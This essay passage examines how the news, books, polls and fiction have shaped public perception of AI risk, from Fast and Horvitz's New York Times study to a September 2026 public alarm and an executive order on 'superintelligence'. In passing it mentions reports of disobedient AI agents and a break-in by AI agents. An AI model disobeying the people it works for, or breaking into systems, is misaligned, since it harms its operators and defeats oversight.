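Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, studied how the *New York Times* wrote about AI between 1986 and 2016. They paid people online to rate paragraphs that mentioned AI for optimism and pessimism, and for particular hopes and fears. Coverage rose sharply after 2009 and was more optimistic than pessimistic throughout the period. Fear of losing control of AI grew in the later years, but so did hopes for its use in medicine and education.

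The rise in coverage therefore began five years before *Superintelligence*. Bostrom may have added to the fear of losing control towards the end of the period, but Fast and Horvitz did not try to separate his effect from that of films, famous scientists or progress in AI.

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal looked at a much broader set of stories in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). From 300 works of fiction and nonfiction they drew four hopes, each with a matching fear:

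| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: AI lets people live much longer | Inhumanity: they lose what makes them human |
| Ease: AI frees people from work | Obsolescence: nobody needs them any more |
| Gratification: AI fulfils people's desires | Alienation: they no longer need one another |
| Dominance: AI gives people power over others | Uprising: AI turns that power against them |

Kurzweil promises that AI will help people live indefinitely. Yudkowsky and Soares warn of something close to a machine uprising, though the machine they describe would not need to want to rebel. Readers already knew similar stories, which makes these ideas easier to understand but also easier to dismiss as science fiction.

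Cave and Dihal then worked with Kate Coughlan on a survey of the British public, *"Scary Robots"* (2019). A quarter of respondents thought AI meant robots. Of the eight hopes and fears, only easier lives and longer lives made people more excited than concerned. Few respondents can have read Bostrom, so older stories had presumably shaped most of their expectations.

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) later measured the effect of a product, ChatGPT, on news coverage. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, they analysed 5,846 news articles from the six months before its release and the six months after. Media attention rose tenfold, and journalists connected AI more closely with danger. Other events in those months may also have contributed, including the open letter that called for a pause, though ChatGPT helped to prompt that letter.

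### What the polls can show

The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned.

| Survey | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% |
| December 2022 | 38% |
| August 2023 | 52% |
| August 2024 | 51% |
| June 2025 | 50% |

The only large change in concern came in the first eight months after ChatGPT's release. Concern then stayed level through the spring of 2025, when *AI 2027*, *Empire of AI* and *The AI Con* all appeared. These works may still have had an effect. Other influences could have cancelled it out, and the question might not have measured it, since it is about daily life, not superintelligence.

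A book's direct effect would be hard to detect in a poll. If a book sold 200,000 copies in the United States, an excellent result for serious nonfiction, its buyers would make up less than 0.1 percent of the country's roughly 265 million adults, or about four people in a sample of 5,000. To change the results of a national poll, a book has to reach people indirectly, through journalists, podcasters and politicians, and by then its influence is mixed with that of everything else in the news.

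In April 2025 Pew compared the views of the public with those of more than 1,000 AI experts it had surveyed the year before. Fifty-six percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public. The public was also more likely to predict fewer jobs, by 64 percent to 39 percent. People can worry about jobs without being influenced by books about superintelligence. This worry is also consistent with the distraction experiments, in which people thought immediate harms more likely than catastrophe whatever they had just read.

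People's experience of earlier technology also shapes what they expect. A July 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute found that 62 percent of Americans were concerned about AI and 21 percent were excited. Daniel Colson, who runs the institute and wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, told TIME that people had learned from social media not to assume that technology makes life better.

### The alarm of September 2026

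The public alarm of September 2026 is a good test of whether news or books matter more. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had been on sale for almost a year when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. Nine days later The Ringer, a website best known for sport and popular culture, published *The AI Apocalypse Bracket* (2026), which made fun of the many ways AI might end the world. Sinha attributes the month's alarm to the resignation and the Hugging Face incident, and counts at least one such wave every year since the open letter of 2023.

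Roose's book came out on 6 October. CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI* opened its interview by saying that a "barrage of reports" about disobedient AI agents had made people aware of the danger. KLCC's *In 'The AGI Chronicles,' Kevin Roose details the feuds* (2026) also said the public became aware in the month or so before. The news had evidently created an audience for the book, which his publisher calls an instant bestseller.

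Earlier books may still have affected how people understood the news. MIRI reported in 2025 that journalists were already routinely mentioning rogue superintelligence and that phrases such as "grown, not crafted" were spreading. People who have heard these ideas can see a break-in by AI agents as an early sign of something worse, where others may see only a security failure. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) present the year's incidents as such signs in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, a post for the book's anniversary.

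Sceptical reviewers have adjusted too. In *Is the Superintelligence Debate Over?*, Bacharach (2026) writes that he had ChatGPT list the characters in Roose's book, and he thinks people who call such tools useless are wrong. He still thinks the public is right to distrust executives who sound like messiahs one day and prophets of doom the next.

### What a book does to its message

A publisher usually needs most of a year to turn a finished manuscript into a book. If AI's time horizon grows at the pace it has since 2024, the best systems at publication will be able to complete tasks 8 to 16 times as long as those the best systems could complete a year earlier, when the author described them.

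The delay between writing and publication hurts sceptics more than futurists. A book about what machines cannot do describes the present, so it can be wrong by the time it reaches the shops. Progress in AI overtook Mitchell's discussion of ambiguous pronouns within months. Nobody can check a futurist's predictions for 2045 for decades, and rapid progress in the meantime makes them look better. Sceptics would have the advantage if AI stalled, as it did after several earlier booms.

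Vivid scenarios also work well in books, and they affect how likely people think events are. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group to estimate the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. They asked another group about an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely, but the average estimate was 3.1 percent for the flood caused by an earthquake and 2.2 percent for a flood from any cause.

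The opening of *Life 3.0*, the story of Sable in Yudkowsky and Soares's book and the whole of *AI 2027* could have the same effect. Each added detail makes the story easier to imagine but less likely to come true exactly as told. A vivid story can also backfire, as it did with Levy, who doubted the particular scenarios. Readers who reject the pandemic or the power plants may think they have answered the argument, though it does not depend on either.

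"AI 2027" has a memorable title, but few people who know the title also know that several of its authors expected the main events somewhat later. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025), a member of LessWrong, asked fellow readers to reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 felt much like 2025. Valentine compares the warnings to a Shepard tone, an illusion in which a sound seems to rise for ever but keeps returning to the same notes. Much has changed since that post, so 2028 now looks unlikely to feel much like 2025. But the underlying worry is reasonable, because people who repeatedly hear that AGI is imminent may stop listening shortly before it arrives.

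Yudkowsky and Soares avoided this problem by leaving the date out. The prediction in their title can't become outdated, but that also means nobody can test it by waiting.

### "Super Intelligence" as an official term

Trump's executive order of 29 September 2026 made "superintelligence", the word Bostrom popularised, official US terminology, although Arnold & Porter points out that the legal definition of AI stayed the same.

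Sinha notes that Trump was far from the first to use the term "superintelligence", and links to Bostrom's book. Trump probably picked up the word from the industry rather than from the book. Ilya Sutskever had named a company Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Meta had opened its Superintelligence Labs in 2025, so investors and lobbyists already knew the term.

Under the order, an agency that uses a simple program to sort its mail must call the program super intelligence, which is very far from what Bostrom meant. This will make future surveys harder to interpret. If a pollster asks Americans whether they fear superintelligence, some will think of a machine that could overpower humanity, and others will think of the software that handles their tax returns.
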